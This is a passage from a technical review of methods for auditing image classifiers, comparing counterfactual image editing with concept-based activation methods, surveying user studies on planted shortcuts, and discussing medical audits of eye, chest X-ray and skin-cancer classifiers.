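It favours small changes and few concepts. The weights are the explanation. A positive weight means the concept should be added, and a negative weight means it should be removed.

When a classifier labelled a photograph of a hippopotamus "rhinoceros", CounTEX recommended adding "water" and removing "field". Replacing the background with water in an image editor tested this recommendation on the classifier itself, and the label changed to "hippopotamus". In the training images, rhinoceroses usually stood in fields and hippopotamuses were often in water.

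Translating between the spaces loses some information. The normalised error was 0.22 to 0.25 into CLIP's space and 0.23 to 0.33 on the way back. These errors are much smaller than the difference between two images of the same class (0.68 to 0.77), but the lost information could include a faint texture that the classifier uses and CLIP does not represent.

CounTEX also ranked concepts more accurately than an earlier method based on CAVs. It scored 0.73 to 0.81, compared with 0.58 to 0.71 for the earlier method, where guessing would score 0.5. However, the test treated the attributes that distinguish the two animals or birds as the correct answers, whether or not the classifier used them. An accurate explanation would therefore score lower if the classifier relied on something else.

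*Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (Baia and Cavallaro, 2025) takes its concepts from the image itself. Its method, DeX, explains why a classifier labels a photograph "private" rather than "public". A vision-language model describes the photograph, and a language model reduces the description to tags. For every combination of up to three tags, DeX subtracts the corresponding text direction v_c from the image's embedding x (x' = x − v_c) and checks whether the label becomes "public".

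DeX found at least one such combination for 99.4% of the correctly labelled private images in one dataset and 92% in another. Baia and Cavallaro's own version of CounTEX found one for all of these images in both datasets, but it often changed more than 50 concepts at once. According to a separate tagging model, about 76% of the tags in DeX's explanations were visible in the image, compared with at most 35% for CounTEX.

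These high rates are weaker evidence than they look. The classifier was linear, so subtracting v_c changes its score by the same amount for every photograph, whether or not the photograph shows the concept. The subtraction also changes the embedding a lot. The average cosine similarity between the original and altered embeddings was about 0.64, an angle of roughly 50 degrees, and there may be no photograph with such an altered embedding.

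As a placebo test, Baia and Cavallaro added random noise to the embeddings. With 200 attempts per image, the noise changed the label with a confidence of at least 0.7 for 3% of the images in one dataset and 26% in the other. DeX did much better at the same threshold, but 26% is too high to ignore, so Baia and Cavallaro discard changes with low confidence.

Skipping the image-generation step avoids artefacts and saves time, but gives the auditor no edited image to inspect. When Baia and Cavallaro removed "baby" from an embedding, its similarity to "one year old" also fell. This side effect is harmless, but a less obvious one would be hard to notice. DeX also depends on its tags. For a photograph of six people at a table, the tags omitted the people even though the description mentioned them, so DeX could not test whether their presence made the photograph private.

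### Features that nobody can draw or name

ACE, CRAFT and sparse autoencoders use the classifier's activations on real photographs, so they can find features that a generator leaves out. The standard generator in the StylEx experiments, for example, left out signs of eye disease. Been Kim and colleagues used TCAV on a classifier that grades diabetic eye disease, and found that aneurysms typical of a more severe grade had a fairly high score for the mild grade. This is consistent with the classifier often mistaking mild cases for moderate ones.

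No one needs to have thought of the feature beforehand, either. A general-purpose editor may be unable to draw the pattern of fine lines in the lung, but if the classifier represents that pattern as a direction, a sparse autoencoder could return it as an unnamed feature, along with the scans that activate it. The auditor can suppress the feature and measure the change in diagnosis before asking a radiologist what the scans have in common. Even if the radiologist can't name the feature, the auditor can report the scans and the size of the effect.

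This works only if the auditor's images contain the feature and the classifier represents it in a form the method can separate. Chiaburu and colleagues cite several studies in which concepts did not correspond to single directions. The auditor should also check the result on the images themselves, for instance by blurring the area where the feature is active, as Sharma did with aircraft. Blurring an area of the same size elsewhere in the lung would serve as a control.

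## Comparisons on classifiers whose rule is known

Most of the results so far come from tests that each research group designed for its own method. It is more informative to plant a rule in a classifier, give people different kinds of explanation for the same task, and count how often they find the rule with each kind. Few studies do this, and their participants look for different things, which seems to affect the results a great deal.

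### Counterfactual images, concepts and a plain grid

In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on computer-generated pictures of two invented animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy. A Peeky's legs are tucked in towards the middle of its body, and a Stretchy's legs stick out. In a narrow range of leg positions the two animals were equally likely, so other features were needed to tell them apart. In that range, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue. Stretchies whose legs clearly stuck out also tended to have rounder blocks, though block shape gave no information about the class beyond what the legs gave. Background colour and posture were unrelated to the class.

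A classifier trained on biased images may not use the bias, so the researchers checked by changing one attribute at a time and recording how often the predicted class flipped. They also computed R², which is close to 1 when changing the attribute moves the score in a consistent direction and close to 0 when the direction is random.

They then showed 240 people one of three displays, each with the same number of images:

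- a grid of 50 example images in five columns, sorted by the classifier's score;
- counterfactual images, in rows where one picture gradually changes from one class to the other;
- concepts from the classifier's activations, each shown as example images with the matching regions highlighted.

Participants marked each of five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the classifier. The researchers excluded 48 people, mainly for copied answers or serious misunderstandings. The last three columns give the share of correct answers among the other 192.

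| Attribute | Flip rate | R² | Correct answer | Grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 0.933 | Relevant | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.751 | Relevant | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.307 | Relevant | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | 2.6% | 0.006 | Irrelevant | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture (bending) | 3.6% | 0.000 | Irrelevant | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
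| All five | | | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Overall, counterfactual images did not do significantly better than the grid. They helped most with colour, which matters most to an auditor because it was the hardest bias to find with the grid. But they also misled some people about the background, which they changed very slightly, by 0.045 on a scale where leg position changed by 0.662. Of the 21 participants who mentioned noticing this change, 12 wrongly concluded that the background was relevant.

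The ground truth about which attributes are relevant is also debatable. Bending the animal flipped nearly as many predictions as changing the block shape, but only block shape counts as relevant, because its effect has a consistent direction. Both would count if an attribute only had to change the output sometimes.

The concept group did worse than a person who called everything relevant, who would have scored 60%. Many participants expected the display to highlight a relevant attribute on its own, but it often highlighted the whole animal, which can't separate colour from shape. It is less clear why 81% of them called the background relevant. The result is a weak basis for judging activation methods in general. The concepts came from factorising the activations of one layer, and even the five that Sixt and colleagues chose correlated only weakly with the classifier's score (0.21 to 0.34).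 Participants saw no measure of how much each concept affected the output.

The counterfactual images were unusual as well. The classifier was an invertible network, which can run backwards and turn a point in its activation space into an image:

```
x' = φ⁻¹( φ(x) + α · w )
```

Here φ turns an image into activations, w is the direction that raises the score fastest, and α is the size of the step. The method needs no separate generator, but it needs white-box access and a classifier built to be invertible. The study therefore can't show how well a GAN or a diffusion model would work on an ordinary classifier.

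The study's design also favors the grid. A grid shows only which attributes accompany a high score, and in this study the classifier used every attribute that accompanied the class. If the classifier had ignored block shape, clear Stretchies would still have had rounder blocks, and the grid would have looked much the same. A fairer test would include an attribute that accompanies the class but that the classifier doesn't use.

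### Shortcuts that nobody has mentioned

Participants in that study didn't have to think of colour themselves, because the questionnaire asked about it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested the harder case, in which people are not told what to look for. They trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and planted shortcuts, which are features that accompany a class in the training images but have no real connection with the task. The shortcuts were a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background.

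To confirm that a classifier used its shortcut, they added the shortcut to images that the classifier had assigned to other classes. They counted the classifier as defective if it then assigned more than 85% of these images to the class associated with the shortcut. For a classifier to count as sound, this share had to be below 10% for every shortcut and class.

The study tested TCAV, four kinds of heat map that mark influential pixels, and a method that ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. None of these methods edits images, so the results don't show whether input editing works better or worse than TCAV.

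TCAV distinguished the defective classifier from the sound one when the researchers tested for the tag or the stripes. The blur was hard to detect even when they tested for it. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, they found no significant difference between the two classifiers' TCAV scores, though such a test can miss a small difference. A real auditor would be worse off, because they would rarely have a sound version of the classifier for comparison.

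The heat maps also tended to highlight the tag even when the classifier ignored it. TCAV did not have this problem.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They told only one of the two groups about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Not told, sound classifier | Not told, defective classifier | Told, sound classifier | Told, defective classifier |
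|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who knew about possible shortcuts and saw TCAV scores rejected the defective classifier. Among those who didn't know, the median rating fell from 4 to 3 with heat maps and with TCAV, so these explanations may have made them slightly more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier.

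Willingness to recommend a classifier is also an indirect measure of whether someone has found its shortcut. In their pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues found that people considered a classifier fit for use even when they knew it was biased, so some of the people who gave a 3 or a 4 may have noticed the shortcut and not minded.

A reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), proposes a way to score any type of explanation on how well it reveals an unknown shortcut. It concludes that some explanations may be effective after all.

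### The left-lane study

*OCTET* (2023) includes a user study on the driving classifier later used to test GIFT. The classifier had a planted rule that made vehicles on the left a reason to answer "cannot turn right". Twenty people saw images with the classifier's decision and a counterfactual for each. Another 20 saw the same images and decisions without counterfactuals. Both groups then predicted the classifier's decisions on new images and wrote in their own words what they thought the rule was.

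People predicted 70% of the new decisions correctly with counterfactuals and 52.5% without them. The researchers counted participants as having found the planted rule if their answer contained the word "left". By this measure, 13 of the 20 people who had seen counterfactuals (65%) found the rule, and none of the others did.

With 20 people, the 95% confidence interval for the 65% runs from about 41% to 85%. Marking answers by searching for one word is also crude, because it would accept a remark about lane markings on the left and reject "cars on either side of the road", which describes the fault well.

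The people without counterfactuals saw images with the classifier's outputs, much like the grid group in the animal study, yet none of them found the rule. One likely reason is that they had to think of the left lane themselves, whereas the animal study supplied a list of attributes. This suggests that counterfactual images help more with proposing a concept than with judging a given one. But street scenes also contain many more features that could matter than pictures of block animals do, and the counterfactual group saw twice as many images as the other group. A comparison that varied only whether people had to propose a concept or judge a given one would settle this.

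The study had no group that saw concepts from the classifier's activations, so it can't show whether those concepts would have revealed the left lane to more or fewer people.

### Masking compared with concept vectors

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to run both a current editing method (such as SAIA or DiffEx) and a current activation method (such as CRAFT or a sparse autoencoder) on the same classifier with a planted rule. GIFT and SAIA each did well on planted rules, but neither was compared on those rules with a method that reads activations.

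*Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent comparison. Its method, HnS, hides a concept instead of redrawing the image without it. For "smiling", HnS uses the vision-language model SigLIP to find the 50 images that best match the word and the patches in each image that match it most closely. It blurs or fills those patches and records how far the classifier's probability falls. The score for a concept is the average fall divided by its standard deviation. HnS needs only black-box access but, like any masking method, it can't handle a concept such as lighting.

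They compared HnS with TCAV and with PCBM, which trains an imitation of the classifier that works through named concepts and takes each concept's importance from the imitation's weights. All three methods ranked concepts for the same three networks, on faces and on everyday scenes. These networks had no planted rule, so the researchers checked the rankings by blacking out the area inside each concept's marked outline in a set of images and measuring the average fall in probability.

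| Method | Correlation with the answer key, faces | Correlation with the answer key, scenes |
|---|---|---|
| HnS | 0.42 to 0.62 | 0.26 to 0.34 |
| TCAV | 0.19 to 0.32 | 0.03 to 0.12 |
| PCBM (three versions) | 0.14 to 0.29 | 0.02 to 0.21 |

HnS ranked first on every network, but the answer key measures nearly the same thing as HnS does. Tokas and colleagues acknowledge that this could inflate its scores, and they ran another experiment to address it. TCAV instead tests the effects of small movements in activation space, and its usual score ignores the size of those effects, which can lower its correlation with the answer key.

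The low figures for scenes give reason to doubt masking itself. HnS and the method used to make the answer key both hide a concept and measure the fall in probability, yet their rankings correlated at no more than 0.34. The choice of images, the outline of the mask and how it is filled must therefore strongly affect the ranking, and some of the errors may be in the answer key.

### Repair as a test of discovery

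If an auditor has found the feature that misleads a classifier, acting on the finding should improve the classifier. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, compared repairs based on generated images with repairs based on concept vectors. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals.)

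CFKD generates a counterfactual for each training image and asks a "teacher" whether the feature that should determine the class has changed. Suppose the classifier now labels a face "smiling" because a copyright tag has become bolder, although the mouth is the same. The teacher rejects the new label without anyone having to name the tag, and CFKD adds the image to the training data as "not smiling". It then retrains the classifier and repeats the process.

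The methods based on concept vectors start from images marked as having or lacking the shortcut. P-ClArC finds the shortcut's direction v in activation space and resets every image to a typical value along it:

```
a' = a − (a · v) v + (z · v) v
```

Here, a is the image's activations, v has length 1, and z is the average activations of images without the shortcut. RR-ClArC instead retrains the classifier with a penalty for responding to v.

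The score is the average accuracy over four groups: each of the two classes, with and without the shortcut. A classifier that used only the shortcut would get two groups right and two wrong, and score 50%. The last two columns show CFKD with other counterfactual methods in place of its usual one, SCE.

| Task (shortcut) | No repair | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD with SCE | CFKD with ACE | CFKD with DiME |
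|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1% | 78.6% | 78.6% | 94.5% | 51.1% | 51.1% |
| Smiling (copyright tag) | 51.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% | 79.4% | 62.1% |
| Blond hair (sex) | 72.7% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% | – | – |
| Tissue (hospital) | 55.3% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% | 55.3% | 48.4% |
| Follicles (size) | 65.9% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% | – | – |

CFKD with SCE did best on four of the five tasks. On squares and tissue, CFKD with ACE or DiME did no better than leaving the classifier unchanged, while both concept-vector methods helped considerably. The results therefore support using counterfactuals generated by SCE, but not counterfactuals in general.

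The methods also received different information. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC got perfect labels for the shortcut, so their scores measure only how well they repair the classifier, not whether they can discover the shortcut. Bender and colleagues say that this put CFKD at a disadvantage, but CFKD also received valuable information. Its teacher in these tests was a network trained on extra data from which the researchers had removed the artificial correlation. In a separate test on the squares, a human teacher also improved the classifier, while a teacher that answered at random reduced it to chance performance.

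Better accuracy doesn't prove that CFKD found the planted shortcut either, because CFKD also improved classifiers whose training data had no planted correlation. Its developers suggest that it corrected other, unknown shortcuts, but the teacher's extra training data could also have helped. A more direct check is to edit the shortcut itself and compare how often the classifier's prediction flips before and after the repair. Bender and colleagues show a few examples in which the counterfactuals changed the copyright tag before the repair and the facial expression afterwards, which suggests that CFKD did correct the planted shortcut.

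Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, came closer to the conditions of an audit by running each method that needs shortcut labels twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy. SpRAy groups images with similar heat maps so that a person can see which ones the classifier treats alike. CFKD was the most consistently effective method. SpRAy worked poorly when features were complex or when very few images broke the link between shortcut and class, so finding the shortcut was a serious obstacle for the methods that need labels. Both researchers had worked on CFKD, so an independent comparison would still be valuable.

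### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

The organisers should test every method on the same classifiers, all of them ordinary trained networks. An invertible network suits one way of making counterfactuals, and SAIA's benchmark suits rules that can be described briefly in English. The organisers should confirm each planted rule by changing one attribute at a time in the program that draws the images, as Sixt and colleagues did. This gives reference answers that don't depend on masking or on any of the generators under test.

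People who develop none of the methods should choose the rules. A useful set would include rules based on an object that is easy to name and edit, a background blur, and a texture that nobody has a word for, as well as a rule that either of two features can satisfy. The comparison should also include an attribute that accompanies the class but has no effect on the output, and at least one classifier without a shortcut. Otherwise, a method that reports every correlation would score well.

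Access to the classifier is harder to equalise, because reading activations requires more access than editing inputs. One comparison could give every team white-box access and let the editing teams use gradients. Another could give the editing teams only the classifier's scores, which would show how much an auditor loses when the owner refuses to share more. In both cases, each team should be allowed to submit the same number of images to the classifier, say 10,000, including any it uses to train a generator or a proxy.

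The people interpreting each method's results should get the same amount of time, the same number of images and equally good instructions. They should describe the rule in their own words before they see a list of attributes, so that the study measures proposing concepts separately from judging them. Markers who don't know which method a participant used should count wrong concepts as well as right ones.

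The groups would also have to be much larger than OCTET's. A study needs about 170 people per group to reliably distinguish a method with which 65% of people find the rule from one with which 50% do. This needn't be very expensive, since Sixt and colleagues estimated that testing one more method against their grid, presumably with groups of about 80 as in their own study, would cost around £1,400.

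## Audits of medical-image classifiers

An auditor of a real diagnostic classifier has no planted rule to check an answer against. People also read medical audits to learn about the disease, and they can easily mistake a finding about the classifier for one about the patient.

Take a classifier that predicts from a photograph of the outer eye whether someone has low haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2024), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, found that thicker eyeliner raised the score of such a classifier. Three different claims are at stake:

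```
Response:      E[ f(I) | do(C = 1) ]  ≠  E[ f(I) | do(C = 0) ]
Association:   P( C | D )             ≠  P( C | no D )
Causation:     P( C | do(D) )         ≠  P( C | do(no D) )
```

The response claim is that adding eyeliner to an image changes the classifier's output. The association claim is that people with low haemoglobin in this dataset wear eyeliner more or less often than people without it. They probably wear it more often, since women are more likely than men both to have low haemoglobin and to wear eyeliner. The causation claim, that low haemoglobin makes people wear eyeliner, is absurd.

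Editing images tests only whether the classifier responds to a feature. Testing whether the feature is associated with the diagnosis requires recording both for unedited images, and testing causation requires medical evidence from outside the images. These three claims are easier to confuse when the feature is a pale eyelid than when it is eyeliner.

### Eight classifiers of eyes and chests

Lang and colleagues used StylEx, the GAN-based method that Oran Lang had helped to develop, on eight classifiers:

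- **Outer-eye photographs**, from a diabetes screening programme in Los Angeles: cataract, low haemoglobin, and poor control of blood sugar.
- **Retinal photographs**, from volunteers in the UK Biobank study: sex, smoking, and high blood pressure.
- **Chest X-rays**, from India and the United States: whether the X-ray is abnormal, and whether the patient is Black.

They meant to study only accurate classifiers, with an AUC of roughly 0.8 or more. (The AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Four of the eight classifiers scored below that, and those for smoking and blood sugar reached only 0.71 and 0.70. An auditor can still identify what a weak classifier responds to, but those features are less reliable signs of the disease.

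The supplement to the 2023 preprint by Lang and colleagues describes how they narrowed down the generator's 5,952 style coordinates:

1. Drop the 2,048 coordinates in the first two layers, which tended to make coarse and often unrealistic changes.
2. Move each remaining coordinate up and down by four standard deviations on 1,000 images. Count the images whose score changes by more than 0.15.
3. Keep the coordinate if this share exceeds about 10% in both classes, or about 20% in one. The team adjusted these limits by hand to leave around ten coordinates per classifier.
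4. Drop any coordinate whose effect has no consistent direction.

This left 42 coordinates. One expert in each field then chose which to discuss, 15 in total, favouring changes that were clear, distinct and physiologically plausible. The last criterion is risky for an audit, because a shortcut may well look implausible to a doctor. The team published the full list with expert descriptions, so readers can examine the other 27. For some coordinates, the experts could see a change but could not describe or explain it.

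### What the panel made of the features

The panel for chest X-rays had seven members: a radiologist, two machine-learning engineers, two epidemiologists, a specialist in human–computer interaction and a scientist with broad medical experience. For the eye photographs, two ophthalmologists replaced the radiologist. The clinicians first described what changed in the animated examples. The social scientists then added their comments, and every member reviewed all the notes and searched the literature before the group met.

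The mix of backgrounds helped in interpreting the eyeliner feature. The engineers had called it "eye makeup". A clinician suggested that makeup was a proxy for sex. The wider panel noticed that only black eyeliner was changing and asked whether the effect would hold for people with darker skin.

| Feature increased by the edit | Effect on the score | Panel's interpretation | Evidence besides the edit |
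|---|---|---|---|
| Spokes of clouding in the lens | Raises "cataract" | Known sign | A visible hallmark of one type of cataract |
| Narrowing of retinal arteries | Raises "high blood pressure" | Known sign | Medical literature |
| Size of the heart's left ventricle | Raises "abnormal" | Known sign | Medical literature |
| Eyeliner | Raises "low haemoglobin" | Stand-in for sex | The edit also raised the score for "female" |
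| Darkness of the X-ray | Raises "abnormal" | Sicker patients have X-rays in bed | Literature on bedside X-rays |
| Height of the collarbones | Lowers "Black" | Bedside X-rays again | Counts of X-ray views by race |
| Corneal arcus, a pale ring around the iris | Lowers "poor blood sugar control" | Sicker patients had left the programme | Plots of blood sugar and eye disease by age |
| Paleness of the eyelid margin | Raises "poor blood sugar control" | Possible new sign | Studies linking diabetes to disease of the eyelid glands |

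More arcus lowered the score. The clinicians, who first saw the arcus without knowing its effect, expected the opposite, because arcus comes with age and blood sugar control probably gets worse with age. Researchers who knew the dataset then helped to work out an explanation, which was that the programme referred patients with serious diabetic eye disease elsewhere, so the older patients who remained were unusually healthy. Plots of blood sugar and eye disease against age supported this.

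The clinicians' first explanation was plausible, but it explained the opposite of what the classifier did. The second explanation is better because the team checked part of it against patient data. But the plots concern age, and nobody reports measuring arcus in the unedited photographs and comparing it with blood sugar.

The result for collarbones was similar. Collarbones sit higher in X-rays taken at the bedside, and the panel expected Black patients to have more of these X-rays because they are admitted to hospital more often. Higher collarbones should then have raised the score for "Black", but they lowered it. The team found that 68.9% of X-rays of Black patients were taken at the bedside, compared with 75.9% for White patients, which fits the direction of the effect. Across all non-Black patients the share was 75.1%, so a classifier that used only the type of view would have an AUC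 of about 0.53. The actual classifier had an AUC of 0.96, so nearly all of its performance must come from something else.

The paper is also inconsistent about exposure. Its abstract and discussion link "abnormal" to underexposed X-rays, but its results link it to overexposed, darker ones. The panel's notes also describe darker images, so the link to overexposure is probably correct, but a developer trying to fix the problem would have to look at the edited images to be sure.

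For the 15 features, the edits support the claim that the classifier responds to them, provided that each coordinate changed only what the panel saw. Lang and colleagues call the features "correlated" with the score and warn that their method was not designed to assess causality. They are right about the disease but too cautious about the classifier, since changing an input and observing the output is an experiment. Any support for a causal link between a feature and a disease comes from earlier medical research, as with the enlarged heart. For the pale eyelid, there is only a hypothesis. More conspicuous bones raised the score for "Black", but the panel declined to conclude that the difference was biological, because nutrition, environment and other unmeasured factors also affect bone.

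### Five skin-cancer classifiers

Lang and colleagues note that the kind of GAN they use can struggle with skin photographs, where background, lighting and camera angle vary. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used a different GAN to audit five classifiers that separate melanoma from harmless look-alikes, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*. The audit later appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, and DeGrave (2024) gives a revised account in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*.

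Two of the classifiers, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, came from phone apps. The team extracted the weights from the apps' Android files and rebuilt the networks so that they could compute gradients. An auditor can therefore sometimes get white-box access without the owner's help if the classifier runs on the user's device. The other three were DeepDerm, which reproduces a well-known academic classifier; ModelDerm, an academic classifier with a later version approved for use in Europe; and a smaller, retrained version of the winner of a 2020 competition. Developers of some other prominent systems declined to share their models.

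For each photograph, the generator produces one version that the classifier classifies as benign and one that it classifies as malignant. The generator is trained to produce images that look real, receive the intended score from the classifier, and can be turned back by the generator into something close to the original. The readers compare two generated images, not a generated image with the original, as recommended in the section on measurement.

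The team also fixed a flaw in the method they started from, *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*. Its discriminator compared each edited image with real images with the same score, so the generator could lower its loss by adding whatever was common in "malignant" photographs, including features that the classifier ignored. (TIME has a similar weakness.) The new discriminator compares edited images with real images of every kind, so adding such features no longer lowers the loss. The generator can still change two features together, as happened with skin tone and lighting.

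The team needed ten generators, one for each classifier on each of two image collections. Each generator took between a week and a month to train on one graphics card. One collection contained 20,260 dermoscopic images, which are taken through a magnifying instrument, and the other contained 889 ordinary clinical photographs.

### What the dermatologists recorded

Two dermatologists rejected images with visible artefacts. The team kept only photographs for which the edits had worked on all five classifiers. This left 100 dermoscopic and 92 clinical photographs, with one pair per classifier, or 960 pairs in total. The readers didn't know which classifier a pair came from or which image was "malignant". For each pair, they chose the image that looked more like melanoma, then listed the differences. They wrote the first 100 sets of answers in their own words, and the team grouped these into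 a menu that still allowed new entries. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so the whole set would take one reader about 24 hours.

| Feature | Which way it moved the classifiers | Medical standing |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Dermatologists use it |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually malignant | Dermatologists use it |
| Irregular pigment network | Malignant, in three classifiers | Dermatologists use it |
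| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Depends on the classifier | Debatable |
| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually benign in dermoscopic images | Debatable; may indicate the part of the body |
| Pinker surrounding skin | Depends on the classifier | Almost certainly undesirable |
| Darker surrounding skin | Malignant in clinical photographs | Worrying, whether it reflects skin tone or lighting |

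A classifier's response to a feature can be the opposite of that feature's association with disease. Darker lesions are more often melanomas, but they shifted ModelDerm's predictions towards "benign" on dermoscopic images, which it had not been trained on. Anyone who used these responses to learn about melanoma would wrongly conclude that darker lesions are less likely to be melanomas.

How often the readers noted a feature is a poor measure of how strongly a classifier responds to it. They noted a difference in pinkness most often for the competition classifier, in 42% of its pairs, but DeepDerm's output changed the most when the team later altered the colour directly. The two readers also usually agreed on the direction of an effect but differed in how often they noted it.

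Lesion size is a standard warning sign for melanoma, but it is missing from the table. This doesn't show that the classifiers ignore size, because DeGrave points out that this type of generator may have trouble changing it.

### A second kind of edit

To check the finding about pinkness, DeGrave and colleagues used a formula to shift the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images, then ran each classifier on the results. DeepDerm scored pinker images as more benign and Scanoma scored them as more malignant, as with the generated pairs. This is good evidence that the classifiers respond to pinkness, because the formula doesn't change texture or shape. It doesn't show where in the image the colour matters, because the shift tinted both the lesion and the skin around it. The team concluded that the classifiers respond to overall colour balance, but they could be responding to the colour of the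 lesion alone. Tinting the lesion and the surrounding skin separately would distinguish these explanations.

The team couldn't check most other features this way, since no formula can add a feature such as an irregular pigment network to an image. They tried a similar check with brightness to separate skin tone from lighting, but the results depended on the method. The audit therefore leaves open whether the classifiers respond to dark skin itself or to lighting. Either would be a concern, because cameras often expose dark skin poorly.

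To judge association, the team relied on the dermatological literature and the opinion of specialists. That evidence can change, as it did for brown spots. No established guideline for diagnosing melanoma includes them, but DeGrave cites a later study that found sun damage around melanomas more often than around harmless moles. A feature that had looked like a shortcut may therefore be a useful clue. Sun exposure contributes to both the spots and the melanoma, but the melanoma doesn't cause the spots.

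A feature can still be unsafe for a classifier to use when it results from the disease. DeGrave describes classifiers for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, that relied on chest drains. Doctors insert a drain after diagnosing the pneumothorax, so such a classifier does well on patients who have already been diagnosed and may miss those who haven't. A 2024 study of chest X-rays, *Reconstruction of patient-specific confounders in AI-based radiologic image interpretation using generative pretraining*, used generated images to make such traces of treatment visible. The people who read the images for the study agreed closely on these traces, with a kappa of at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

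### What expert readers can confirm

Agreement among readers shows that they see the same thing in the images, but the classifier may not use it. In later studies, readers answered different questions.

In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging based on diffusion models* (2025), five ophthalmologists sorted 20 real and 20 edited retinal photographs into healthy and diseased. They correctly classified 81% of the real images and 78% of the edited ones. The edits therefore contained signs that doctors recognise. With only 200 judgements, however, the odds of a correct answer could have been less than half as high for edited images as for real ones (odds ratio 95% interval 0.41 to 1.65). Fainter changes that no doctor noticed could also have affected the classifier's output.

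In *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, three pathologists ticked features on a prepared list for original and edited tissue images. Such a list is better for checking known signs than for finding a shortcut. Pinkness appears in DeGrave's table because the dermatologists in that study could write down whatever they saw. The pathology survey also always placed the original image on the left, so the pathologists could tell which image had been edited.

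*Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026), the newest and most cautious of these studies, had readers rate edited "healthy" mammograms alongside real ones, and both often got middling scores for realism. The researchers chose not to compare the classifier's predictions within matched pairs because they thought this would reveal little about what it had learned. That seems too pessimistic, since a matched pair with suitable controls is the most direct test of how a classifier responds to an edit, and it tells an auditor more than realism alone.

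### Checks on real patients

An auditor can change some features on the patient instead of in the image. DeGrave describes an earlier study of a skin-cancer classifier approved for use in Europe. Researchers compared its outputs before and after someone marked the patient's skin with gentian violet, a surgical dye. The lesion was the same both times and no generator was involved, so the comparison tested the response claim in nearly ordinary use.

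Lighting, camera settings and eyeliner would be just as easy to vary. Varying the lighting and camera settings might settle the question about dark skin that the brightness edits left open. For eyeliner, Lang's panel proposed repeating the analysis on subsets of patients, with sex as a rough proxy for makeup use. This would test the association, because if it came only from the difference between men and women, eyeliner should not predict haemoglobin among women of similar age. To test the classifier's response, the auditor could photograph the same women before and after they removed their makeup, since their haemoglobin would hardly change in between.

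## What each approach can establish about the decision rule

An auditor who writes "the classifier uses glasses" could mean any of four things:

1. **Existence.** Some edit that involves glasses changes the output for some image.
2. **Average effect.** Adding glasses changes the output by a given average amount on a stated set of images.
3. **Rule.** The output follows a stated rule that involves glasses, such as "old if the face has glasses or grey hair".
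4. **Mechanism.** An internal variable that represents glasses helps to produce the output.

### The evidence for each claim

One pair of images is enough to prove that an edit can change a classifier's label. Kelly and colleagues proved this each time they altered a small patch of a brain scan and the label changed. Later findings can't overturn such a result, because the classifier will always give the same outputs for the same two images. But a pair of faces with and without glasses doesn't show how often glasses change the label, or even that the glasses were responsible, since the edit may have changed something else in the image.

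An average effect holds only for a particular set of images, so the auditor has to say which set. The average can also be zero even when glasses change many individual outputs.

A decision rule predicts the classifier's output for every image. The auditor should write the rule down before seeing the outputs for the test images, because it is easy to adjust a rule to fit outputs already seen. One wrong prediction refutes a rule that is claimed to be exact, but a rule that is right for 97% of images may still be worth reporting with its error rate.

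The mechanism claim is about the inside of the classifier, so it isn't just a stronger version of the rule claim. A variable for glasses could contribute to the output while the rest of the rule remains unknown. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) lists three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information in its task, and the part must be capable of misrepresenting the property. A direction in activation space would therefore have to vary with glasses, later layers would have to respond to it, and it would have to be capable of error, such as signaling glasses on a face that has only heavy eyebrows. A probe that predicts glasses from a layer's activations tests only the first condition.

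| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Methods that can supply it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | One pair of images with different outputs | Any method that makes counterfactual images, including StylEx, TIME and V-CECE | Whether glasses or a side effect changed the output, and how often this happens |
| Average effect | Successful edits on a random sample, with controls and a margin of error | The editing tests in GIFT and DiffEx; matched photographs | Effects in other sets of images and in small subgroups |
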